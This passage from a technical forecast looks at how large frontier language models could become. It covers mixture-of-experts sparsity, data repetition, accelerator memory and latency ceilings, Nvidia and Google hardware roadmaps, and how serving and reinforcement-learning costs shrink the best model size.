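| Design | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
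|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 41 trillion | 41 trillion | 820 trillion |
| 8x sparsity | 36 to 72 | 22 to 30 trillion | 170 to 240 trillion | 1,100 to 1,550 trillion |
| 30x sparsity | 42 to 150 | 15 to 28 trillion | 450 to 850 trillion | 1,200 to 2,200 trillion |

Sparsity lowers the number of active parameters by at most a factor of three but raises the total by a factor of 4 to 20. A forecast of total parameters therefore depends more on the assumed sparsity than on the tokens-per-parameter ratio. A model reported to have 500 trillion parameters could do less arithmetic per token than a dense model with 41 trillion.

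### Why developers short of compute choose high sparsity

Developers can rarely choose a model's total parameter count, because the model has to fit on the hardware that will serve it. When that total is fixed, less training compute favours higher sparsity. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. It was 32 or more at 10²¹ FLOP, 16 at 10²², 8 at 10²³ and one (a dense model) at 10²⁴. With eight such accelerators, 16 experts were still best at 10²⁴ FLOP.

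Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2, a larger example, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which with 32 billion active parameters comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Moonshot had kept the one trillion total parameters but chosen 8x sparsity, the model would have had 125 billion active parameters, and the same compute would have covered only 4 trillion tokens, or 32 per active parameter. That is far below Nesov's 120 and below the 36 to 72 in the table for 2030, although the scaling law from Ludziejewski and colleagues gives only 8 to 17 for 8 experts with much less compute. The model would also have needed four times as much arithmetic for each token it served.

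With ten times the compute, the 8x model could train on 40 trillion tokens, or 320 per active parameter, which is ample. The 31x model would need 155 trillion tokens to use the same compute, far more than any developer has disclosed using. A developer with that much compute would get a better model by choosing the lower sparsity.

Nesov argues that Chinese developers in general have filled the memory of their serving systems with about a trillion parameters, but have kept the number of active parameters low because they lack either the compute to pretrain a denser model or the money to serve it. If so, the 20x to 33x sparsity of open-weight models is a poor guide to the designs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have larger compute budgets. This is plausible, but nobody outside those companies can check it.

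### Sparse models need more text

Sparse models use up a stock of unique text sooner than dense models. With 200 trillion unique tokens, the 8x models in the table for 2030 would make five to eight passes over the text and the 30x models six to eleven, compared with about four for the dense model.

Jha and colleagues tested how repeated training text affects dense models and sparse mixture-of-experts models. They trained both kinds with the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion, and the same number of training tokens, but varied how many of those tokens were unique. Repetition began to degrade the sparse models at four passes over the data and the dense models at eight. The sparse models still had lower loss up to 16 passes, but the dense models had lower loss by 32.

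The damage from repetition tracked total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters lost about as much as sparse models with 80 million active parameters but 158 million and 244 million in total. Jha and colleagues think the router adds to the problem because its assignment of tokens to experts becomes fixed early in training, so each expert trains on the same small part of the text again and again.

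Jha and colleagues' results conflict with Chai and Xiong's rule that repetition does less harm when there is more unique text per parameter. Quadrupling both the unique and the total tokens hardly changed the effect of repetition. If this holds at larger scale, more unique text would not protect a very sparse model from repetition.

Stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising, recovers part of the lost performance. With heavy dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, sparse models beat dense ones even past 64 passes, though no method matched training on all-unique text. At the five to eleven passes of the 2030 examples, a sparse model would probably still beat a dense one, but by less than the laws for unlimited text imply. The lead could be smaller still, because the largest model in these experiments had 8.5 billion total parameters and larger models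 began to suffer after fewer passes.

### Routing slows the hardware

The cost formula assumes that every FLOP is equally easy to deliver. In a large mixture-of-experts model, each layer's experts are spread across many accelerators, so each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back in every layer. *GC-MoE K3* divides each layer's 896 experts among groups of 8, 16 or 32 accelerators, so each accelerator holds 112, 56 or 28 experts. The more experts a model has, the more time chips spend on this traffic and on starting many small calculations.

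Sarkar and colleagues combined their scaling law with a model of how fast a given cluster can train each design. For a run of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the best design counting FLOP alone was the sparsest they allowed, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive, or 67x sparsity. But above 25x sparsity, four Nvidia B200 servers could not deliver that much useful computation in the five days allotted. With the hardware and time fixed instead, the best sparsity was at an intermediate value, and the predicted loss was 0.031 lower than at 67x. In pretraining runs of up to 250 billion total parameters, they also found that the design that did best per FLOP was not the one that did best per hour of hardware.

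The best sparsity depends on the cluster's network, so it can rise as hardware improves. Using smaller experts also helps. In the Amazon runs, splitting each expert into four reduced the loss at the same total size, but splitting it into eight gave no further gain. *Kimi K3* reports that at its sparsity "routing and optimization become first-order challenges", and Moonshot built a training method that gives every accelerator an equal share of the tokens. Moonshot advises running the model on 64 or more closely linked accelerators.

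### How sparse frontier models should be

Nesov expects the largest models to stay near 8x sparsity through 2027 and to reach about 30x from 2028, when larger groups of linked accelerators can hold them. Loss kept falling as sparsity rose in all three sets of experiments when total size was not limited, which is an argument for even higher sparsity. But this trend is weak evidence about extremely sparse models. With unlimited text and memory, a model could store an answer for every input and look it up with almost no arithmetic, so the assumptions alone imply some advantage for very sparse designs.

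Denser models also seem to do better at some tasks than their loss predicts. Abnar and colleagues found that, among models with equal loss, sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension but about equally well at language understanding and world knowledge. They suspected that the sparser models did too little computation per token. Longer reasoning could make up for this. On grade-school mathematics problems, one sparse model gained more accuracy from each extra word of reasoning than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, but a result from a single model is weak evidence.

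With only 23 billion active parameters, K2-Horizon ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and of multi-step tasks with tools, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). It trails on expert-level science questions and on factual recall. The weak recall fits Li's finding that knowledge depends on total parameters, of which K2-Horizon has few by 2026 standards. The science gap could come from the low active count, the small total or the training data, and the results don't show which.

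For a developer with plenty of compute but too little text, moving from 8x to 30x sparsity seems modestly worthwhile. By most estimates at 10²¹ FLOP, it would help about as much as doubling the compute, before any losses from repeated text and slower hardware, but the model would need roughly three times as much storage. A range of 8x to 30x is therefore a sensible assumption for frontier models, with the lower end more likely where text is more limiting than compute.

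## How accelerator memory, bandwidth and latency limit model size

At 8x to 30x sparsity, the 2030 training budget gives a model with 170 to 850 trillion total parameters. The chips that run it must hold all these parameters in memory and read them fast enough to keep users from waiting too long. Memory size, reading speed and the delay in moving data between chips therefore limit total parameters.

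### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens at once. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each one takes another pass through the model.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time a single chip needs to read a dense model's parameters from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and calculate with them in one pass:

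time per pass = max(p · N/B, 2 · N · b/C)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, N the number of parameters, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of tokens processed together and C the chip's speed in FLOP per second. The left-hand term is the reading time and the right-hand term is the arithmetic time. The formula takes the larger because a chip can do both at once. Reading takes the same time however many tokens share the pass, while arithmetic grows with each token. The two times are equal at

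b* = p · C/(2B)

Nvidia lists its newest chip, Rubin, at 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 4-bit precision, with a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second. At half a byte per parameter, b*, the number of tokens per pass at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters from memory, is about 456. Processing fewer tokens per pass leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time, while processing more makes users wait longer without reducing the chip time per token.

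During prefill, a single prompt of 500 tokens is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so arithmetic limits speed. The same is true of pretraining, because the whole text is available in advance. During decode, each request adds only one token to a pass, and a chip often lacks the memory to hold hundreds of long conversations, so memory bandwidth limits speed instead. A dense model with 200 billion parameters occupies 100 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a Rubin chip reads in 5.2 milliseconds. One such chip therefore can't give any user more than about 190 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

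Sparsity reduces arithmetic but barely reduces the weights that must be read from memory, because the tokens in a pass together use nearly all the experts. If every token picked 16 of Kimi K3's 896 experts at random, a pass with 256 requests would leave only about 1% of each layer's experts unused. Decode speed therefore depends mostly on total parameters.

### What the KV cache stores

In each layer, attention uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is to the newest one, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the chips store them in a KV cache to avoid processing the whole conversation again for every new token.

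The key-value cache grows with every token, and each user needs a separate one. For each token, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of its 126 layers, and each key or value has 128 numbers. That makes about 258,000 numbers per token, or half a megabyte at 16 bits each, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 52 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of HBM. The model's parameters take up 405 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which leaves room for four such conversations.

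Parameters and KV caches compete for the same memory, so a larger model leaves room for fewer or shorter conversations. According to Jon Peddie Research, memory capacity determines how large a model and how many caches fit, and bandwidth determines how fast the model generates text. Caches also use bandwidth, because generating each token requires reading that user's whole cache. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists decoding with large caches among the workloads that gain most from faster memory.

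### How many parameters fit

A scale-up system is a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work almost as one machine, so each layer of a model can be split across its chips. Nvidia sold the H100 and H200 in linked groups of eight. The largest linked group for its GB200 generation is a rack of 72 chips. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025), for a total of 13.8 terabytes.

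Links between scale-up systems are much slower. A company with a model too large for one system can still chain several together, with the first system running the early layers and passing its results to the next. In his LessWrong projection, Nesov assumes that parameters take up half the memory and KV caches the other half. The ceiling is then

total parameters = n · (M/2)/p

where n is the number of chained systems, M is the memory of each, and p is again the number of bytes per parameter. Two GB200 racks at 4 bits can hold 27.6 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, the two halves cancel, so the ceiling in trillions of parameters equals the total memory in terabytes. Two H100 servers hold about 1.3 trillion, less than GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill only a tenth of one GB200 rack, and even a 10-trillion-parameter Mythos 5 would fit in one.

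### How long a chain users can tolerate

Every system added to the chain makes each token take longer. The time T that a system needs to read all its memory once is its capacity divided by its bandwidth. A GB200 chip reads 192 gigabytes at 8 terabytes a second, so T is 24 milliseconds. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes at the same bandwidth, so T is 36 milliseconds. Rubin has 288 gigabytes at 19.2 terabytes a second, so T is 15 milliseconds.

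A request passing through n systems waits for each one to read its parameters, which fill half the memory and take T/2. That adds up to n · T/2. The caches add less. While one group of requests is in one system, other groups are in the others, so each system stores the caches of n groups but reads only one group's at a time. Reading one group's caches in all n systems takes T/2 altogether. The time per pass is therefore

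n · T/2 + T/2 = (n + 1) · T/2

Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens a second for each user. He assumes that speculative decoding, a method of guessing several tokens ahead, yields three tokens per pass. A pass can then last 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds, so with T in milliseconds

n ≤ 75/T − 1

The target speed matters most for reasoning models and reinforcement learning, where answers can be very long. A 100,000-token answer takes about 21 minutes at 80 tokens a second and about 83 minutes at 20.

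The table applies both formulas at 4 bits per parameter. The forecasts for unreleased systems are Nesov's.

| System | Status | Memory per system | Time to read it (T) | 75/T − 1 | Systems chained | Ceiling on total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 chips | Released | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2.1 | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server, 8 chips | Released | 1.1 TB | 29 ms | 1.6 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
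| GB200 rack, 72 chips | Released | 13.8 TB | 24 ms | 2.1 | 2 | 27.6 trillion |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | Released | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 1.1 | 1 | 20.7 trillion |
| Rubin rack, 72 chips | Released in 2026 | 20.7 TB | 15 ms | 4.0 | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra "Kyber" rack, 144 chips | Forecast | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4.8 | 4 | 442 trillion |
| Eight linked Kyber racks, first Feynman chips | Forecast | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3.7 | 3 | 1,770 trillion |
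| Eight linked Kyber racks, later Feynman chips | Forecast | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4.4 | 4 | 2,950 trillion |

The GB300's ceiling is lower than the GB200's only because the method fills all the memory. A company could leave a third of each GB300 rack's memory empty, read the rest in 24 milliseconds and chain two racks, as with the GB200. The extra memory is still useful for serving more users or longer conversations.

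Bandwidth matters more than capacity for the largest possible model. Combining the two formulas, and allowing fractions of a system, gives a ceiling at 4 bits of

total parameters in trillions = 0.075 · B − M

where B is now the bandwidth of the whole system in terabytes a second and M its memory in terabytes. For a Rubin rack, with B = 1,382 and M = 20.7, that is 83 trillion.

A company can exceed these ceilings by serving a larger model more slowly. At 40 tokens a second instead of 80, the ceiling rises to 69 trillion parameters on GB200 racks, 62 trillion on GB300 racks and 187 trillion on Rubin racks. OpenAI may have done this with GPT-4.5. Nesov thinks the model had about 7 trillion parameters and notes that OpenAI released it before GB200 racks were available. A model of that size would have needed a chain of five eight-chip servers, and memory reads alone would have limited it to about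 44 tokens a second.

### Delays between chips

The calculation above treats each system as a single machine with no internal delays. Erdil includes them. When chips divide a matrix multiplication among themselves, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next multiplication can start. An ordinary layer has four multiplications that have to happen in sequence. Erdil estimates the delay for each at 2 microseconds times (√G − 1), where G is the number of chips. For a dense model with L layers and short prompts, at the best batch size, the time per pass is

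8 µs · L · (√G − 1) + p · N/(G · B)

where B is the bandwidth of one chip. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the delays, so beyond a certain number of chips the model slows down. The fastest number is

G = (p · N/(4 µs · L · B))^(2/3)

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Reading it at the memory bandwidth of one H100 would take 42 milliseconds. The formula predicts a maximum speed of about 236 tokens a second, or 4.2 milliseconds per token, using about 26 chips. When Erdil compared this prediction with market data, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served the model at about 150 tokens a second, within a factor of two of the predicted maximum. Running at the maximum speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest arrangement.

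Erdil's formula also gives a rough idea of how far delays lower the ceilings in the table. For a model with 100 layers on 72-chip racks, delays add about 6 milliseconds per pass regardless of the number of racks, because each layer runs in only one rack. Two chained GB200 racks would then deliver 71 tokens a second instead of 83, and four Rubin racks 69 instead of 80. To keep 80 tokens a second, a company would have to cut the chain to one GB200 rack or three Rubin racks, which lowers the ceilings to about 14 trillion and 62 trillion parameters. These figures are approximate because mixture-of-experts models exchange data in a different pattern from the dense models in Erdil's formula. They are in line with Nesov's guess that real speeds would be nearer 60 tokens a second.

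The two analyses differ on whether chaining is useful. Erdil thinks it is usually worse than running separate copies of a model, and expects Nvidia's chips to need it only rarely. That is right for models that fit in one system, as every disclosed frontier model does in a 72-chip rack, but Nesov's ceilings apply to models too large for a single system.

### Which of Nvidia's racks exist

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that its Rubin rack had shipped, but the chip's memory is slower than first promised. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reproduced an earlier specification table that listed its bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second. The table still gave that figure in February, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), and Nvidia lowered it in September without an announcement. Nvidia also cut the speed of the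 links between chips from 3.6 to 3.0 terabytes a second.

A Rubin chip takes 15 milliseconds to read its memory, compared with 13 at the original speed. Both speeds allow a chain of at most four racks, but any further cut in speed would reduce that limit to three racks and the maximum model size to 62 trillion parameters.

The 442 trillion ceiling depends on Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip, and on Kyber, the 144-chip rack that Nvidia designed for it. When Nvidia first announced Rubin Ultra, it planned a terabyte of memory per chip and about 150 terabytes per rack, Wccftech reported. Nesov assumed shorter memory stacks and 110 terabytes per rack. Reports since the summer of 2026 suggest that even 110 terabytes is too high.

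The original Rubin Ultra combined four processor dies in one package. At the end of June, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* that Nvidia had dropped it for a two-die version. A week later, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that the Kyber rack would be delayed by more than a year, to 2028. According to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* ("SemiAnalysis breaks more news before the market opens"), the cause is a 78-layer circuit board that replaces more than 20,000 cables between the rack's computing and switching trays. Nvidia planned to join two ordinary racks back to back as a stopgap, but cancelled this after cloud companies objected to the odd design and its maintenance needs. SemiAnalysis also expects a system that links eight ordinary racks with optical connections to be delayed or to ship only in small volumes.

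Nvidia denied the delay and said that its roadmap was unchanged, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026), in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, repeated in November that the roadmap was on track. The denial does not settle how much memory the chip will have. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* described test versions with as little as 192 gigabytes and with the older type of memory that Rubin uses. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) links the tests to a worsening HBM shortage.

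If the two-die chip has half the memory that Nesov assumed and Nvidia sells it in 72-chip racks, each rack would have 27.6 terabytes. Four racks would hold about 110 trillion parameters, a quarter of the ceiling in the table. With 192 gigabytes per chip, a rack would have the same memory as a GB200 rack and four would hold 55 trillion, although a company could chain more racks if the smaller memory took less time to read. Until Kyber racks ship, 110 trillion is a safer assumption for the Rubin Ultra generation than 442 trillion.

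The two Feynman rows, which cover the chip generation after Rubin, are even more speculative. Nesov estimated the memory from the expected progress of memory makers and assumed that Nvidia would link eight Kyber racks into one system. SemiAnalysis expects the optical switches for these links to be ready in the Feynman generation, but the Kyber rack itself has to work first.

### Google's TPUs

SemiAnalysis thinks that Nvidia's difficulties leave room for competitors, and that AMD's MI500X and Google's TPU v8i could be linked into larger systems than Rubin Ultra. Google designs its TPUs (tensor processing units) for far larger groups. Ironwood, announced in 2025, has 192 gigabytes of HBM per chip and links up to 9,216 chips, for a total of 1.77 petabytes. At about 7.4 terabytes a second, a chip reads its memory in 26 milliseconds. The latency formula therefore allows only one system, but that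 system can include all 9,216 chips.

A full Ironwood group has enough memory to hold about 1,770 trillion parameters at 4 bits, as many as the first Feynman systems in the forecast, but delays make this impractical. Each chip connects directly to only six neighbours, so data for distant chips has to travel through others. By Erdil's formula, again with 100 layers, a group of 256 chips would hold 49 trillion parameters and run at about 79 tokens a second. A group of 1,024 would hold 197 trillion but run at only about 59. The estimate for the larger group is very uncertain, because Erdil's approximation becomes less accurate as the group grows and Google could reduce the delays by arranging the work differently.

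TPUs could probably serve a model of 50 trillion parameters or more without waiting for Kyber. Anthropic rents TPUs as well as Nvidia chips, so a delay to Kyber would not hold back all developers equally.

### What loosens the limits, and what it costs

The ceilings already account for speculative decoding. A small draft model, or an extra component of the main model, predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake, so the chips read the parameters once for several tokens. The arithmetic for rejected tokens is wasted. If the draft model predicts four tokens and the main model accepts two on average and adds the next one, the chips do the arithmetic for five tokens to produce three.

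The gain depends on how predictable the text is, and the ceilings depend heavily on the gain. With two tokens per pass instead of three, the ceiling halves to about 14 trillion parameters on GB200 racks and 41 trillion on Rubin racks. At one token per pass, no released system in the table could reach 80 tokens a second with its memory full.

Storing parameters at lower precision raises the ceiling on model size in proportion, because each parameter takes less memory and less time to read. The table assumes 4 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, which Nesov thinks may prove important for very large models, every ceiling halves, and four Rubin racks hold 41 trillion parameters. Lower precision also adds small errors to the model's calculations, so developers have to weigh the loss of quality against the gain in size.

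Compressing the KV cache raises the limit on model size only modestly. Llama 3.1 405B already uses one common method, in which each group of 16 attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens, shares one set of keys and values. Without sharing, its cache for a 100,000-token conversation would be 16 times larger, at about 830 gigabytes. Sharing gives the heads less varied information to work with. Even if the cache took up no memory and no reading time, the ceiling on Rubin racks would rise from 83 to 104 trillion parameters, because reading the parameters takes up most of each pass. Smaller caches mainly let a rack serve more users at once.

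Companies can also move caches out of HBM. A Rubin rack has up to 54 terabytes of ordinary memory attached to its central processors, and Nvidia's storage platform extends the cache into flash drives, according to Hashrate Index. The link to ordinary memory runs at 65 terabytes a second for the whole rack, about a twentieth of the speed of HBM. This works well for the caches of paused conversations, such as when a user is reading an answer, but is too slow for caches in use during decode.

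A more radical option is to spread each layer's experts over several scale-up systems, as DeepSeek does with DeepSeek-V3. The systems read their experts at the same time, so adding systems raises capacity without adding reading time. But every token's data then has to cross the slower network between systems twice in every layer. A model with 92 such layers, like Kimi K3, would need 184 crossings in a pass of 37.5 milliseconds, which leaves at most 0.2 milliseconds for each crossing even if reading took no time. On Rubin, the network between racks has less than a sixth of the bandwidth of the links inside one, 0.45 against 3 terabytes a second per chip. Nesov doubts that the largest models could keep up a good speed this way without much more chip time per token. He also sees little reason to try, since a model that is already very sparse gains little from more inactive parameters.

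Specialised chips avoid much of the delay in reading parameters by keeping them in memory on the processor itself. Nvidia sells racks of such chips, called Groq 3 LPX, to run alongside its Rubin racks, and advertises up to 35 times as much output per megawatt for trillion-parameter models when the two are combined. Each Groq chip has very little memory, so holding a large model takes a great many of them. Nvidia's comparison stops at 2 trillion parameters.

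## What large models cost to run, and how use changes the best size

A model can fit in a rack's memory, answer quickly and still cost too much to use. The rule for splitting compute ignores this, because it counts only the arithmetic of training, and the developer also pays for every token the model reads or writes after release. Each of those tokens takes a forward pass of about 2N operations. If T is the number of tokens the model processes over its working life, then

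lifetime compute ≈ 6 · N · D + 2 · N · T

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla rule in this way at the company Databricks. Earlier writers had discussed the trade between training and serving, but only informally or for a single level of use.

Serving a model takes as much arithmetic as training it when 2NT = 6ND, which happens when the number of tokens processed in serving (T) is three times the number of training tokens (D). The number of parameters (N) cancels out, so this ratio is the same for large and small models. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, for example, and serving a model trained on that much text takes as much arithmetic as training it after 108 trillion tokens.

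For a popular model, 108 trillion tokens is not many. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers were sending and receiving nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through the API for Google's models in autumn 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. At about 46 trillion tokens a day, this traffic passes 108 trillion in less than two and a half days. Google's total across all its products was over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or just over 100 trillion a day, according to *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (Thurrott, 2026).

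These totals cover many models of different sizes. A single model with 5% of the interface traffic would take about 47 days to reach 108 trillion tokens, still much less time than most models stay on sale. The point of equality rises as training runs grow. The 2030 baseline trains on 820 trillion tokens, so its point of equality is about 2,460 trillion, or 53 days of all Google's interface traffic at the October 2026 rate.

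### Why writing tokens costs more than the arithmetic

The formula assumes every operation takes the same chip time, but an operation takes far more when generating an answer than when training, because memory bandwidth limits generation speed and leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time.

Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their theoretical speed when training and reading prompts, but only 1% when writing output. At those rates, writing one token takes as much chip time as training on 17. The 1% figure comes from the low end of 2022 measurements, and companies now batch requests better. Most developers charge about five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. If their costs differ by the same ratio, and chips read prompts at 50% of their theoretical speed, then they write at about 10%.

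| Kind of token | Operations | Share of chip speed used | Chip time compared with a training token | Tokens that cost as much as training on 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6N | 50% | 1 | 36 trillion |
| Input | 2N | 50% | 0.33 | 108 trillion |
| Output, at a fifth of the input efficiency | 2N | 10% | 1.7 | 22 trillion |
| Output, as Sardana and colleagues assumed | 2N | 1% | 17 | 2.2 trillion |

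Comparing models by money instead of operations can reverse the conclusion. Sardana and colleagues considered a model of Chinchilla's quality that would process 2 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them output. A model of Chinchilla's size needed only 1.3% more operations than the size that needed the fewest, but it cost 36% more than the cheapest size.

Two things, however, reduce the cost of running a large model. Companies can serve it at 4 or 8 bits per parameter, which makes each operation cheaper than in training. Most tokens are input, according to Nesov, and many repeat earlier input that the chips already hold in a cache. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens.

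### How heavy use shrinks the best model

The Chinchilla rule gives the combination of model size (N) and amount of training text (D) that reaches a given quality with the least training compute. Serving costs depend on N but not on D, so including them always makes the best model smaller than the rule gives, and trained on more text.

The size of the effect follows from the loss law. Suppose the developer makes the model 1% smaller and adds just enough training tokens to keep the loss the same. Lifetime compute stops falling when

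α · A/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) · β · B/D^β

When T = 0, this is the original balance between the size penalty and the data penalty. When T = 3D, the developer should accept a size penalty about twice as large as the data penalty.

The table gives solutions to this condition, using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated. The models in every row have the same predicted loss as a model with 2.3 trillion active parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The last column compares each model's lifetime compute with that of the 2.3-trillion-parameter model processing the same number of tokens.

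| Tokens processed after release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Lifetime compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 16 | 0% |
| 108 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 69 trillion | 50 | 14% |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 198 trillion | 240 | 50% |
| 10,000 trillion | 0.55 trillion | 807 trillion | 1,460 | 71% |

Use at the point of equality therefore cuts the best size by about 40%, and ten times as much use cuts it by about 65%. The extra training compute is modest at first, with the 1.4-trillion-parameter model needing only 13% more than the original.

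The savings in the lower rows are overestimates, because over-training takes a lot of text. The third row needs about 200 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that developers have at most that much unique training data of all kinds, perhaps half of it text. A developer who is short of text therefore can't shrink a model as much, even when heavy use favors a smaller one.

Developers have over-trained their small models most. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2 at the same size on 2 trillion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The ratio of tokens to parameters rose from about 140 to 290, and then to nearly 1,900.

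### Evidence that over-trained models keep improving

The loss law predicts that training on more text always lowers a model's loss, but DeepMind fitted it mostly to runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Some researchers suspected that very small models would eventually stop learning. In 2023 De Vries suggested that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size could never match the full-size model, however long it trained.

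Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. At every model size, the loss was still falling at the highest ratio tested, which was 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model. Above 20 tokens per parameter, extra compute lowered the loss at about the same rate regardless of the ratio. Scores on question-answering and reasoning tasks improved along with the loss.

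The same runs showed that the law exaggerates the benefit of very long training. When Sardana and colleagues fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it predicted larger gains from extra text than the longer runs produced. Shrinking a model as far as the table above suggests would therefore take more tokens than the table lists, so the best size under heavy use is somewhat larger.

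*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) found that one model can take up to 3.5 times as long to answer as another with the same number of parameters, depending on their internal shapes. A developer who cares about serving therefore has to choose the shape together with the size. The paper also criticizes the lifetime formula for needing an estimate of T before training starts. This is a serious practical weakness because demand for AI models has been hard to predict.

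Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered models that make several attempts at each question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Each attempt takes 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts and colleagues trained models of up to 901 million parameters and gave each the same compute budget for answering. The model with 37 million parameters could make 27 attempts, while the one with 901 million could make one.

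The small, heavily over-trained models did best on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 37-million-parameter model answered 49.9% of questions correctly, against 27.3% for the best model with a Chinchilla-like ratio and the same training compute. After fine-tuning, the small over-trained models still did best on all three tasks that Roberts and colleagues tested. The best degree of over-training was somewhat lower than before, consistent with earlier findings that over-trained models are harder to adapt.

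These results are weak evidence about frontier models. The largest model had under a billion parameters, and success rates on some tasks were well below 1%. Counting a question as solved when any attempt is right also assumes there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A test suite can do this for a program, but there is no comparable check for a legal opinion.

Erdil expects larger models to gain more as inference budgets grow. Small models may lose track of long texts or miss complex patterns, and more attempts do not fix these problems. If so, the best model size rises as chips get cheaper. Roberts and colleagues found that their recommended degree of over-training barely changed with the inference budget, but their tasks were too short to reveal the weaknesses Erdil describes.

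### Why frontier models shrank in 2024

Erdil attributes the shrinkage of models after GPT-4 to four main causes, the first of which was demand. Developers had planned models up to 2023 as if training were the main expense, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 then brought far more users than they expected. Meta, for example, responded by training Llama 3 70B on 7.5 times as many tokens as Llama 2 70B while keeping the size the same. Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic also used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, to make GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

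Developers were also moving from the 2020 scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule, which calls for a smaller model and more training text at any given compute. Long reasoning at answer time added to the pressure toward smaller models. When a model writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, the cost per visible token rises about elevenfold, and a generation speed that once matched human reading becomes too slow to read comfortably.

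Synthetic text can also raise total compute without a larger model or more training tokens, because a developer can use the extra compute to produce better training text.

A developer can change its scaling rule only once. Erdil also treated the jump in demand as mostly a one-off, and expected spending on serving to grow more slowly afterwards. Google's traffic casts some doubt on that. According to Thurrott, its monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in 2024 to 480 trillion in 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in 2026, so it was still growing about sevenfold a year. In the baseline, training tokens only double each year. If other developers saw similar growth, T has been rising much faster than D, and the pressure towards smaller models has continued. Token counts overstate the growth in cost, though, because small models handle much of the traffic and chips have become cheaper.

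Long reasoning and synthetic text were still spreading when Erdil wrote in December 2024, so their effects continued into 2025. Both effects should fade once every developer uses these methods, unless reasoning keeps getting longer. Erdil also doubted that very small models could keep improving this way.

### How reinforcement learning rewards cheap generation

During reinforcement learning, the model has to generate the text of every attempt it makes at a task. The developer therefore pays the high cost of generating tokens before any customer uses the model.

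Generating a token takes 2N operations and learning from it takes about 6N, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations. Its share of chip time is larger if chips run further below their peak speed when generating than when learning. If they reach 50% of peak when learning and 10% when generating, generation takes about 60% of the time. If they reach only 1% when generating, it takes 94%.

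If the model writes R tokens of attempts and learns from each once, reinforcement learning adds 8 · N · R operations to the lifetime formula. It uses as much compute as pretraining when R is three quarters of D. At that point it cuts the best size by about 40%, as 3D tokens of ordinary use would. This assumes that a smaller, over-trained model learns from practice as well as a larger one with the same loss. Findings that over-trained models are harder to adapt cast some doubt on this.

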